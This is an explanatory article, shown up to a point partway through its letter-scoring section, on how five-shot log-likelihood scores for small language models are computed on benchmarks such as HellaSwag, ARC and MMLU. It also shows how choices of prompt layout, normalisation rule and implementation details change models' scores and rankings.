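# Five-shot log-likelihood evaluation of small language models on commonsense and science benchmarks: why the protocol changes the rankings

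## What is a five-shot log-likelihood score, and how is it computed?

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.2-1B got 63.4% of 10,042 multiple-choice questions right under one scoring method and 25.5% under another. The questions came from HellaSwag, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) in which each item offers four possible endings for a short passage, so random guessing gets about 25%. Both methods put five solved examples before the question in the prompt (the text given to the model), and both used only the probabilities the model gave to the candidate answers, not any text it might write. The 63.4% came from comparing the probabilities of the four endings themselves. The 25.5% came from listing the endings under the letters A to D and comparing the probabilities of the letters.

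Both numbers are five-shot log-likelihood scores. Such a score is the share of questions on which a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one, with five solved examples ("shots") placed before each question. Researchers and developers use these scores mainly for small language models, which here means models with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Many of the models compared this way have fewer than 3 billion. Computing a model's score on a benchmark requires choosing the wording of the prompt, the examples, what to score, how to correct for answer length, and how to average. These choices make up the protocol.

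### Tokens, probabilities and base models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, and different tokenizers split it in different places. In *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the most common method splits the string "(taxonomy" into "(t", "ax" and "onomy", while theirs splits it into "(" and "taxonomy".

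Given any text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives " Paris" a high probability and " cheese" a very low one. The model outputs only these probabilities, so to generate text, software picks a token according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It has not had the further training that can teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Given an exam question, it may well continue with a second one, because exam papers list one question after another.

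This makes it awkward to mark what a base model writes. Free text is also hard to mark more generally, because a correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what is being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. Multiple choice avoids it by fixing the possible answers in advance. But software still has to extract the chosen option from the model's text, usually with pattern-matching rules, and a rule that suits one model's output can miss another's answers. A right answer in an unexpected format is then hard to tell from a wrong one.

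Reading probabilities avoids the extraction step. It also works for models too weak to write a coherent answer, which is why Biderman and colleagues consider it particularly useful for small models and base models. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *OLMES*, a standard for such evaluations proposed by the Allen Institute for AI, that tasks requiring free writing, mathematical reasoning or code tend to give less useful signals for models early in training.

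Evaluations of instruction-trained models have moved towards marking generated text. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, uses probabilities to score base models and written answers to score the rest. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranked answers by log-likelihood for models with downloadable weights, but had to use generated text for closed models because their owners do not give access to the probabilities. Biderman and colleagues concede that generated answers are closer to how people use models, and they point to evidence that the two approaches can disagree. A log-likelihood score is therefore best read as a measurement of which answer a model assigns the highest probability, which may differ from the answer it would write.

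### The benchmarks

Nine multiple-choice tests account for most of the published comparisons. Eight cover commonsense or school science; the ninth, MMLU, is a broad knowledge test that developers often report alongside them.

| Benchmark | Task | Options | Chance level | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
| PIQA | Choose the workable way to reach a practical goal, such as removing rust stains | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
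| Social IQA | Judge how people feel or act in an everyday social situation | 3 | 33% | 1,954 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with one of two nouns, where only the sense of the sentence decides | 2 | 50% | 1,267 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer a question about everyday objects and concepts | 5 | 20% | 1,221 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer a grade-school science question | 4 | 25% | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer a harder question of the same kind | 4 | 25% | 1,172 |
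| OpenBookQA | Combine a science fact with everyday reasoning | 4 | 25% | 500 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 4 | 25% | 14,042 |

The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. It differs between tests, which makes raw scores hard to compare. For example, 55% is poor on PIQA but respectable on OpenBookQA. The 25% chance level for the two ARC sets is approximate because a few questions have three or five options.

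For the five tests from HellaSwag to CommonsenseQA, the last column counts the validation set, which evaluators use when the answers to the official test set are not public. Some protocols also score only part of a benchmark. Gu and colleagues use a fixed random sample of 1,000 questions from each of HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA and ARC-Easy. They reason that prompt formatting and similar choices change scores by more than the precision gained from extra questions. One HellaSwag score may therefore be based on 1,000 questions and another on 10,042.

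Many current benchmarks date from a time when researchers first trained a model on a benchmark's own training questions and then tested it, and they came with no official recipe for scoring a base model without that training. Most later work follows the recipe in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which described the log-likelihood procedure mainly in an appendix. Other researchers then added changes that became common but do not appear in that paper. According to Biderman and colleagues, much of this knowledge passed informally from team to team. This history probably explains a good part of the variety in protocols.

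### The algorithm, step by step

Most evaluators use an evaluation harness, software that runs benchmarks on models under a given protocol. The most widely used is the LM Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues develop. The steps below describe text scoring, in which the prompt does not list the options and the harness scores the full text of each answer. Papers often call this the cloze formulation, or CF.

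1. Build the prompt. The harness takes five questions from outside the test set, writes each one out with its correct answer, and adds the test question with the answer left blank. In the ARC-Challenge prompt of Gu and colleagues, each example has a line starting with "Question:" and a line starting with "Answer:", and an empty line separates it from the next. The first asks which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands, and gives the answer "dry palms". After the fifth example comes the test question, and the prompt stops at the word "Answer:".

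2. Append a candidate answer. The harness makes one copy of the prompt for each option and puts that option's text at the end. A question with four options gives four strings, identical up to the final words.

3. Run the model on each string and read off the probability of each answer token. A single run produces a next-token prediction for every position in the string at once. The harness discards the predictions inside the prompt and keeps those that concern the answer. The probability of the first answer token depends on the prompt, the probability of the second depends on the prompt and the first answer token, and so on.

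4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood of the answer.

5. Take the option with the largest sum as the model's choice. Many protocols first adjust the sums for an answer's length or for how common its wording is.

6. Repeat for every question. The score is the percentage of questions on which the choice matches the correct answer.

In symbols, let x be the prompt and let a be a candidate answer made up of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₘ. Then

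log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

where p(a₂ | x, a₁) stands for the probability of token a₂ given the prompt and the token a₁. With k options, the model's choice is the one for which log P(a | x) is largest. With N questions, of which the model gets C right, the accuracy is C/N.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and products of small numbers soon become too small for a computer to handle precisely. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which answer is most probable. Log-likelihoods are never above zero, and the closer one is to zero, the more probable the answer.

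The five examples in step 1 show the model what the task is. As Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, a base model can struggle to infer from a short prompt alone what kind of text should follow, and solved examples make this clear. The model learns nothing permanent from them because its parameters don't change. The choice of examples also affects scores.

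Letter scoring, which the literature calls the multiple-choice formulation (MCF), changes steps 1 and 2. The prompt lists the options with their labels, and the candidate answers are just "A", "B", "C" and "D". Each letter is normally one token, and a single run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so one run per question is normally enough. Text scoring needs up to one run per option, or about 40,000 strings for the full HellaSwag set, each including its five examples. A harness can skip the run for a one-token answer, because the run for any other option also gives that token's probability.

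WinoGrande reverses the usual scheme, in which the context stays fixed and the continuation varies. In an example from Gu and colleagues, John moved a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the next sentence has a blank followed by "is small". The options are "garage" and "backyard". For text scoring, the harness fills the blank with each option to make two contexts, then compares the probability of the continuation "is small." after each. One practical benefit is that corrections for answer length make no difference, because both options have the same continuation.

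### One question worked through

Suppose the prompt ends with this question: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are "whirlpool bath" (the correct answer), "coffee cup", "cup" and "puddle". The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Option | Log-probability of each token | Sum | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath (correct) | −7.0, −2.5, −2.5 | −12.0 | 0.0006% |
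| coffee cup | −6.2, −1.5 | −7.7 | 0.045% |
| cup | −5.0 | −5.0 | 0.67% |
| puddle | −4.5, −1.5 | −6.0 | 0.25% |

"Cup" has the largest sum, so the harness records it as the model's choice and marks the question wrong. The correct answer ranks last, and "cup" is about 1,100 times as probable.

In the table, "cup" has a log-probability of −5.0 straight after the question but −1.5 after "coffee", because "cup" often follows "coffee" in text. Each additional token lowers the sum by adding a negative number, which puts the three-token correct answer at a disadvantage to the one-token "cup". "Whirlpool" is also a rare way to begin any answer, so its first token has a log-probability of −7.0. Adjustments for length and for commonness are meant to correct for these two effects.

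The four probabilities in the last column add up to less than 1%. The rest goes to strings that are not among the options, such as "bathtub", which would be a sensible answer. The comparison covers only the four options, so a model could rate "bathtub" as by far the most probable answer and still be marked wrong.

Accuracy also ignores everything except which option scored highest. If further training raised the sum for "whirlpool bath" from −12.0 to −6.5, the model would have improved a great deal on this question, but its accuracy would not change. At −4.9, its answer would change from wrong to right. Qian and colleagues raise this objection to accuracy as a measure of early training, and some protocols average the probability of the correct answer instead.

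### Implementation details that change the score

Anyone who writes this algorithm in code has to settle several things that the formula leaves out. Papers often do not report them.

The first is where the prompt ends and the answer begins. In running text, the space before a word is usually part of the word's token, so " dry" and "dry" are different tokens with different probabilities. If the prompt ended in a space and the answer began without one, the resulting token sequence would be rare in the training data. The LM Evaluation Harness therefore ends the prompt at "Answer:" and moves the space to the front of each candidate. Spacing also matters when the answers are letters, because the tokenizers of Llama 2 and OLMo treat an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues put a space before each label in the list of options so that the label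 and the letter after "Answer:" are the same token.

Another error can come from tokenizing the prompt and the answer separately, which does not always give the same tokens as tokenizing the joined string. In 2023 an error of this kind affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models. Participants in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* traced the low scores of Meta's LLaMA models to the way an older version of the harness encoded the context and the continuation. One participant estimated the average loss at about 5 points and calculated that LLaMA-65B would score 63.7% on MMLU after the fix, above Falcon-40B-Instruct. Hugging Face later updated the leaderboard.

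The tokenization fault seems to have lowered the scores of the LLaMA models only, so running every model through the same code did not make the comparison fair. This is a counterexample to an argument in a second thread from the same period, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, where one participant argued that such discrepancies matter little because every model faces the same prompt and their ranking should not change.

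Some models need a special token that marks the start of a text. Developers insert it at the start of documents during training. Gu and colleagues name Google's Gemma as a family that requires it. A harness that omits the token tests such a model on input unlike its training data.

Five examples plus a long question may exceed the number of tokens a model can take in, and the harness must then cut something. Cutting from the right removes the test question itself, while cutting from the left removes the earliest examples, so that a nominally five-shot question may have only three or four complete examples in front of it. A contributor to the second thread, who had implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper, reported that results there depended on the model's context length for this reason. Gu and colleagues cap every input at 2,048 tokens for all models and found that only a few MMLU questions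 reach the cap. Truncation should rarely matter for the short questions in the commonsense and science benchmarks.

Rounding can also change a model's answer when two options have almost equal sums. Computers round the numbers inside a model, and the rounding can vary with the type of graphics processor and with how many questions the harness processes at a time. Gu and colleagues regard the problem as hard to avoid unless evaluators treat sufficiently close sums as ties, which they leave for future work. They advise against loading a model at reduced numerical precision unless the results are identical. Exact ties require a rule, and few papers state one. An exception is *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which presents a method for adapting language models. It averages scores per token and breaks ties by choosing the option with the larger raw sum, then the one that comes first alphabetically. One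 flipped answer changes a score by 0.2 points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and by 0.01 points on the full HellaSwag set.

MMLU's 57 subjects differ in size, so averaging over all 14,042 questions can give a different score from averaging the 57 subject scores. Biderman and colleagues consider the question average correct, which the benchmark's official script uses, and warn that using the subject average can shift results by several percentage points. Gu and colleagues prefer the subject average because it represents the range of fields better, and they found smaller gaps. Among their 15 models, most of them released in 2023 and 2024, the largest difference was 1.6 points with letter scoring and 0.5 with text scoring. This evidence suggests the choice matters little for small models, as long as a comparison uses the same average for every model.

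The combined effect of such decisions appears in the five-shot text scores that Lee and colleagues and Gu and colleagues published for the same model, Llama-3.2-1B.

| Benchmark | Lee and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 37.3% | 43.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| HellaSwag | 63.4% | 67.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 40.1% | 42.0% |
| PIQA | 76.3% | 73.7% |
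| WinoGrande | 58.6% | 62.5% |

The gaps run from 1.5 to 6.2 points, and the direction reverses on PIQA. The teams' protocols differed in several ways. Lee and colleagues averaged over five random draws of examples, used the bare question as the prompt and divided each sum by the number of tokens. Gu and colleagues wrote "Question:" and "Answer:" around most items, picked their examples by hand, varied the correction by benchmark and sampled 1,000 questions from the larger tests. The two tables don't show how much each difference contributed, but "five-shot, text scoring" is far from a full description of a protocol.

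### Who uses these scores

Developers often use these scores before a model is finished. One common use is choosing between several collections of training text. Training a full-size model on each would be too expensive, so developers usually train a small proxy model on each collection, score the proxies, and choose the data behind the best one. Qian and colleagues studied this situation with 26 models of 2 billion parameters, in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish, that differed only in their training data. They scored each model at 11 checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. Developers also commonly score a single model's checkpoints to see whether training is on track while there is still time to change something.

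Researchers also use the scores to test single design decisions. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1.8 and 8 billion parameters that differed only in the tokenizer, and compared them on 11 benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande. They used text scoring for the multiple-choice tests, though without solved examples. At the end of training, the two smaller models both averaged 44.1%, and the two larger ones averaged 51.0% and 51.6%. The conclusion that the new tokenizer does no harm depends on gaps this small, so a protocol that shifts scores unequally by several points could change it.

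The most visible use is comparing released models, in the reports that accompany them and on public leaderboards. Here too, the choice of protocol can mislead developers as well as change a model's rank. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from EleutherAI that is larger than the small models discussed here, gets 72.4% on ARC-Easy with text scoring and 26.5% with letter scoring. They argue that if letter scoring had been the custom when the model appeared, its developers could easily have concluded that their training data were worthless and spent a great deal of time and computing power fixing the wrong problem. Qian and colleagues found a similar risk among small models. They scored six Norwegian models under two five-shot protocols, and the rankings were largely reversed, with the same collection of training text at the top of one and the bottom of the other.

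## How should answers of different length and commonness be compared?

When a harness scores the text of each answer, longer answers and those with rarer wording tend to score lower. Both length and rare wording counted against the correct "whirlpool bath" in the bath question. Evaluators either use the summed log-likelihoods as they are or adjust them with a normalisation rule. Across 15 base models, the choice of rule changes the average score by 17 points on HellaSwag and 21 on OpenBookQA.

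### Why raw sums favour short and common answers

The penalty for length grows quickly. Suppose two endings are equally natural and a model gives every token in both a log-probability of −2. If one ending has five tokens and the other has ten, their sums are −10 and −20, so the shorter one is about 22,000 times as probable under the model.

Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, looked for this bias on HellaSwag. For each question they compared the length of the correct ending with the median length of the wrong ones. Over the whole benchmark the two were about equal, so length gives no clue to the answer. But where Mistral-7B went wrong with raw sums, it showed a strong preference for shorter endings. Dividing each sum by the ending's length in characters reduced this preference, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 81.0%. (One passage in the paper describes raw sums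 as favouring longer answers, but the plots point to shorter ones, as does the arithmetic.)

Raw sums of log-probabilities are also biased against rare wording. A rare phrase gets a low probability after almost any question, so a low sum doesn't necessarily mean that the answer fits the question poorly.

### Four rules and one question

S is the log-likelihood log P(a | x). Evaluations commonly use one of four rules to turn S into a score, then choose the option with the highest score.

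- None: the score is S.
- Per token: the score is S / m, where m is the number of tokens in the answer.
- Per character: the score is S / n, where n is the number of characters in the answer.
- PMI: the score is S − log P(a | u), where u is a neutral prompt without the question, such as the single word "Answer:".

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper used the per-token rule for many tasks and PMI for a few, including ARC and OpenBookQA. The LM Evaluation Harness reports the raw result as "acc" and the length-corrected result as "acc_norm". It also offers PMI, which Biderman and colleagues call nonstandard.

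Two of these rules can be implemented in more than one way. The harness documentation defines length in bytes, but Pimentel and colleagues note that the harness actually counts characters. The two counts are the same for plain English but differ for accented letters and other scripts. Gu and colleagues include the space before the answer in its length, which matters most for very short answers. For example, "cup" scores −1.25 with the space and −1.67 without it. For PMI, the neutral prompt can be "Answer:", an empty string or the token that marks the start of a text, and the choice changes the scores.

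The table below shows the rules' scores for the four answers to the invented bath question. The answers have 15, 11, 4 and 7 characters, including their leading spaces. The fifth column lists an invented log-likelihood for each answer after the neutral prompt.

| Option | None | Per token | Per character | Log-likelihood without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath (correct) | −12.0 | −4.00 | −0.80 | −16.0 | **+4.0** |
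| coffee cup | −7.7 | −3.85 | **−0.70** | −8.7 | +1.0 |
| cup | **−5.0** | −5.00 | −1.25 | −5.5 | +0.5 |
| puddle | −6.0 | **−3.00** | −0.86 | −8.0 | +2.0 |

The four rules give four different answers. "Cup" wins on the raw sum, as before. "Puddle" wins per token because its second token is easy to predict from its first, which pulls up the average. "Coffee cup" wins per character for a similar reason: after "coffee", the word "cup" adds four characters, counting the space, but lowers the sum by only 1.5. Averaging favors answers with predictable endings, whether or not they fit the question.

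PMI measures how much the question changes the probability of each answer. Without the question, "whirlpool bath" is about 36,000 times less probable than "cup". Adding the question makes "whirlpool bath" about 55 times as probable as before, compared with 7 times for "puddle" and less than 3 times for the two cups. Only PMI picks the right answer here, but the numbers are invented to show how the calculation works and are not evidence for the rule.

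### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) made the main theoretical case for PMI in *Surface Form Competition*. The bath question is their example, taken from CommonsenseQA. The probability that a model gives to an unlisted answer such as "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", although both express much the same idea. They call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one particular wording of a concept. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "Canada" higher when the option reads "U.S. of A."

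Their remedy is domain-conditional PMI, the PMI rule with a neutral prompt chosen to suit the task. The prompt is "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA and "because" for questions about causes. They had found that estimates of an answer's probability with no context varied widely, since developers do not train these models to judge isolated fragments of text. A short task-specific prompt at least indicates what kind of text should follow.

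A second way to read the formula shows why it should help. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | x) / P(a) = P(x | a) / P(x)

and P(x), the probability of the question, is the same for every option. Ranking options by PMI is therefore the same, in theory, as asking which answer would make the question most probable. The answers become contexts for one fixed string and no longer compete with each other or with unlisted synonyms.

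Holtzman and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 16 datasets, giving them no solved examples. PMI was the best rule, or tied for best, on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the model. One of the largest gains was on OpenBookQA, where the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 17.2% with raw sums, 27.2% per token and 42.8% with PMI. Random guessing would get 25%, so raw sums favoured wrong answers. The wrong options in OpenBookQA tend to be more common phrases, and choosing the likeliest phrase without the question scored 10.0%.

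PMI did worse on HellaSwag, where the same model got 34.2% with PMI and 41.4% with per-token scoring. The largest GPT-3 model got 53.5% and 77.2%, respectively. On ARC-Easy, raw sums beat both PMI and per-token scoring for all four GPT-3 models.

To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues rewrote COPA, a set of two-option questions about causes and effects. In the original, the model compares "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the rewritten version, it compares "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so" as contexts for "the bar closed". The scored string is the same for both options, so the rules all give the same result, as they do on WinoGrande. If competition was lowering the accuracy of raw sums, their accuracy should be higher on the rewritten questions.

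The results give this only weak support. Raw accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, with an average gain of 0.7 points. PMI on the original questions beat raw sums by an average of 2.9 points. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw sums do badly, and suggest that the rewritten sentences are less natural. They may be right, but PMI could also gain by cancelling a preference for common phrases, even without competition between synonyms.

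### Why the best rule differs by benchmark

Gu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for five-shot evaluation. They scored their 15 base models, of 1 to 70 billion parameters, under all four rules. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with text scoring throughout.

| Benchmark | None | Per character | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | **74.5** | 73.0 | 61.2 |
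| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | **54.1** |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 47.3 | 46.4 | **49.0** |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 67.6 | 65.3 | **68.4** |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | **78.7** | 76.5 | 70.0 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | **77.6** | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| Social IQA | 51.5 | **57.4** | 56.2 | 53.0 |
| MMLU | 39.5 | **42.2** | 41.9 | **42.2** |

The form of the answers explains most of this pattern. HellaSwag's options are long continuations of differing length, so correcting for length brings a large gain. PMI loses most of that gain because it subtracts the evidence of whether an ending is coherent on its own. Holtzman and colleagues argue that much of the evidence in HellaSwag is of this kind, as the wrong endings are machine-written and, though on topic, slightly odd in themselves.

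OpenBookQA is the opposite case. Many of its answers are short phrases that a model is unlikely to produce, so correcting for how rare the wording is helps a great deal. Gu and colleagues see the same feature in ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

PMI is the worst rule on ARC-Easy and the best on ARC-Challenge, although both sets contain the same kind of school science question. Their designers put a question in the Challenge set if two simple methods, one based on text retrieval and the other on which words occur together, both failed on it. In the Easy questions, familiar associations therefore tend to lead to the right answer. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air", and PMI lowers the scores of these phrases because they are familiar.

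PIQA's two solutions often differ by only a few words. In one item about preparing a guinea pig's cage, they differ only in whether the bedding is ripped paper strips or ripped jeans material. Their lengths are almost equal, so the length rules barely change the score. But bedding made of jeans is odd even without the stated goal, which probably explains why PMI lowers the score by about 13 points.

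Correcting for length can also lower scores. Pimentel and colleagues found that dividing by the number of characters lowered Mistral-7B's score from 58.2% to 52.5% on MMLU and from 42.9% to 38.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They describe the scored string as the option's letter followed by its text. If the prompt lists the options, a model can copy the text after the letter with near certainty, so a long answer's total log-likelihood is only slightly lower than a short one's. Dividing by length would then favour long answers, as it did with "coffee cup". Their MedQA plots do show the correction introducing a length bias.

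The best scoring rule also depends on the models' ability. In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, PMI was best or tied for best on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU for all four models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. For the stronger Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, the per-character rule beat PMI on all of these benchmarks except OpenBookQA. A leaderboard that uses PMI on such benchmarks therefore tends to show a smaller gap between weak and strong models.

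Gu and colleagues chose one rule per benchmark: PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and normalization by character count for the other five in the table. On MMLU, PMI was just as accurate on average, but it needs an extra computation for each answer. Compared with choosing the best rule for each model, fixing the rule in advance lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.6 points on any of these eight benchmarks, though Llama3-8B lost 4.3 on CommonsenseQA. They chose mostly by accuracy, and the most accurate rule may not give the steadiest signal during training.

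Later tests on small models confirm the result for HellaSwag. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, further trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the correct endings of HellaSwag's training questions, then scored them without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | None | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.1% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
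| Qwen3-4B | 57.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7% | 78.1% | 80.2% |

The order of the rules is the same at every size and matches the 2024 average. The 1.7B model scored per character beats the 8B model scored with raw sums, so a comparison that mixed the two rules could rank a model above one almost five times its size. Sood and Savelka did not test PMI, and the models they tested are no longer plain base models because of the extra training.

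### A change of rank on CommonsenseQA

The choice of scoring rule affects rankings on CommonsenseQA because the rules don't raise every model's score there by the same amount. Gu and colleagues' results include Meta's Llama2-7B and OLMo-7B-0424, a 2024 update of the Allen Institute's own 7B model.

| Model | None | Per character | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 71.6% | 63.5% | 59.0% | 70.4% |
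| Llama2-7B | 70.5% | 72.7% | 68.4% | 74.2% |

OLMo-7B-0424 leads Llama2-7B by 1.1 points with raw sums, or about 13 of the 1,221 questions, but trails it by 9.2 points, or about 112 questions, with the per-character rule. Switching from raw sums to the per-character rule lowered OLMo-7B-0424's score by 8 points and raised Llama2-7B's by 2. OLMo-7B-0424 was the only one of the 15 models for which raw sums were the best rule on this benchmark. The four rules lie within about 3 points of each other in the average row for CommonsenseQA, so that row does not show that the choice of rule can have a large effect on a single model and change its rank.

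### Tokens or characters?

Biderman and colleagues prefer to divide an answer's log-likelihood by its length in bytes because its length in tokens depends on the tokenizer. Two models could give every string the same log-likelihood and still get different per-token scores because one splits a word into more tokens than the other.

Gu and colleagues reply that differences between tokenizers don't seem relevant, because the rule is meant to rank the options for one question within one model, which uses the same tokenizer for all of them. They add that counting characters has arbitrary effects of its own. The clearest example is BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about a passage. "Yes" and "no" are one token each, but "yes" has one more character, so dividing by characters gives it an advantage. Switching from tokens to characters raised Pythia-1B's BoolQ score from 56.6% to 61.1%, although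 the model's probabilities stayed the same.

The reply is correct about ranking options within a model, but people compare scores across models. Suppose a second model gives the four bath answers the same sums as the first, but its tokenizer splits "whirlpool bath" into five tokens instead of three. The per-token score of the correct answer rises from −4.0 to −2.4, and the second model gets the question right. Both models assign the same probabilities to the four answers, so the second model gains the point only because of its tokenizer. The per-character scores would be the same for both models.

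Holtzman and colleagues' explanation of why length correction works is also an argument for dividing by tokens. The usual tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. If each token had the same log-probability −c without the question, an answer of m tokens would have a log-likelihood of −cm after the neutral prompt and a PMI of S + cm, or S/m + c per token. Since c is the same for every option, the per-token rule would rank the options exactly as PMI per token does.

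In the averages from Gu and colleagues, PMI gains 21.1 points over raw sums on OpenBookQA, and the per-token rule gains 11.2. On ARC-Challenge, the gains are 5.3 and 2.7. The per-token rule seems to capture about half of PMI's gain on these two benchmarks, with no extra computation.

The two length rules usually give similar scores. Their averages differ by no more than 2.3 points on any benchmark in the table, and Gu and colleagues expect only minor differences where answers are long or similar in length. A single model's scores can differ more when answers are short. On OpenBookQA, OLMo-1B scores 33.0% per character and 38.4% per token, while TinyLlama-1.1B scores 34.8% and 35.8%, so TinyLlama leads per character and OLMo leads per token. These leads are 9 and 13 questions out of 500, too few to show which model is better.

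### Does more probability on the listed options raise accuracy?

If unlisted wordings take probability away from the right answer, a prompt that moves probability back onto the listed options should improve accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They define the probability mass on answer choices (PMA) as the total probability that a model gives to all the listed options. The remainder, 1 − PMA, is an upper limit on the probability that synonyms could have taken.

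This gives a simple test for when competition cannot have changed the model's choice. If 1 − PMA is smaller than the gap between the most probable option and the runner-up, the runner-up would still lose even if it received all the remaining probability. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so competition cannot have changed the choice. In the invented question, the four options together hold about 1% of the probability, and the remaining 99% is far larger than the gap of 0.42 percentage points between "cup" and "puddle". Competition could have changed the choice there, although the test can't show that it did.

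Wiegreffe and colleagues ran six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and found that listing the options in the prompt, together with even one solved example, substantially raised PMA, the total probability a model gives to the answer options. With two examples, competition between different wordings of the same answer could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-trained models' answers. But for two base models, OPT 30B and a version of GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters, listing the options raised PMA and substantially lowered accuracy. A model can learn from the list which strings are allowed without getting better at telling which one is correct.

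They also question whether PMI solves the problem it was designed for. PMI is not guaranteed to select the option whose synonyms have the highest total probability. It also creates a new kind of competition, because an answer that fits many questions has a high probability without any question and so gets a lower PMI score. The GPT-3 paper, which used "Answer:" or "A:" as the neutral prompt, had found that a version of PMI helped on only 5 of 17 datasets. That result seems at odds with the broad gains that Holtzman and colleagues reported a year later.

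Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI improved accuracy when the prompt did not show the options, as in text scoring. It generally reduced accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the options. Only one of their six models was small by the standard used here, so the finding is best treated as a reason to use PMI only with text scoring, where five-shot results for small base models also support it on some benchmarks.

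## Should the model be scored on the answer text or on the answer's letter?

Evaluators correct text scores for length and commonness because the answer strings differ in form as well as in meaning. Letter scoring doesn't need these corrections because every candidate is a single letter, so evaluators can compare the log-probabilities directly. But letter scoring requires a model that can take a multiple-choice test, and many small base models cannot. Gu and colleagues report that Falcon-7B, a base model from 2023, answers 80.6% of ARC-Easy questions correctly with text scoring but only 25.3% with letter scoring, which is about the 25% expected from guessing.

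### One question in three layouts

One ARC-Easy question reads "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron. Besides text scoring and letter scoring, evaluators can use a hybrid that lists the options but scores their full text. With all three methods, the five solved examples come first, in the same layout as the question.

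| Layout | What the prompt shows between the question and "Answer:" | Strings scored |
|---|---|---|
| Text scoring | Nothing | basalt; iron; magma; quartz |
| Letter scoring | A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz | A; B; C; D |
| Hybrid | A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz | basalt; iron; magma; quartz |

With text scoring, the model only has to give "iron" a higher probability than the other three strings, which is close to what it did in training. But the prompt omits the answer choices, so the phrase "the following materials" refers to a list that isn't there, and much of the model's probability may go to an unlisted answer such as "metal".

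Letter scoring requires the model to read the list of options, work out which one answers the question, and then produce its letter. The hybrid drops the last step by scoring the option's words instead. It still compares strings of different lengths, but the penalty for longer options should be smaller because the model can copy most of an option from the list.

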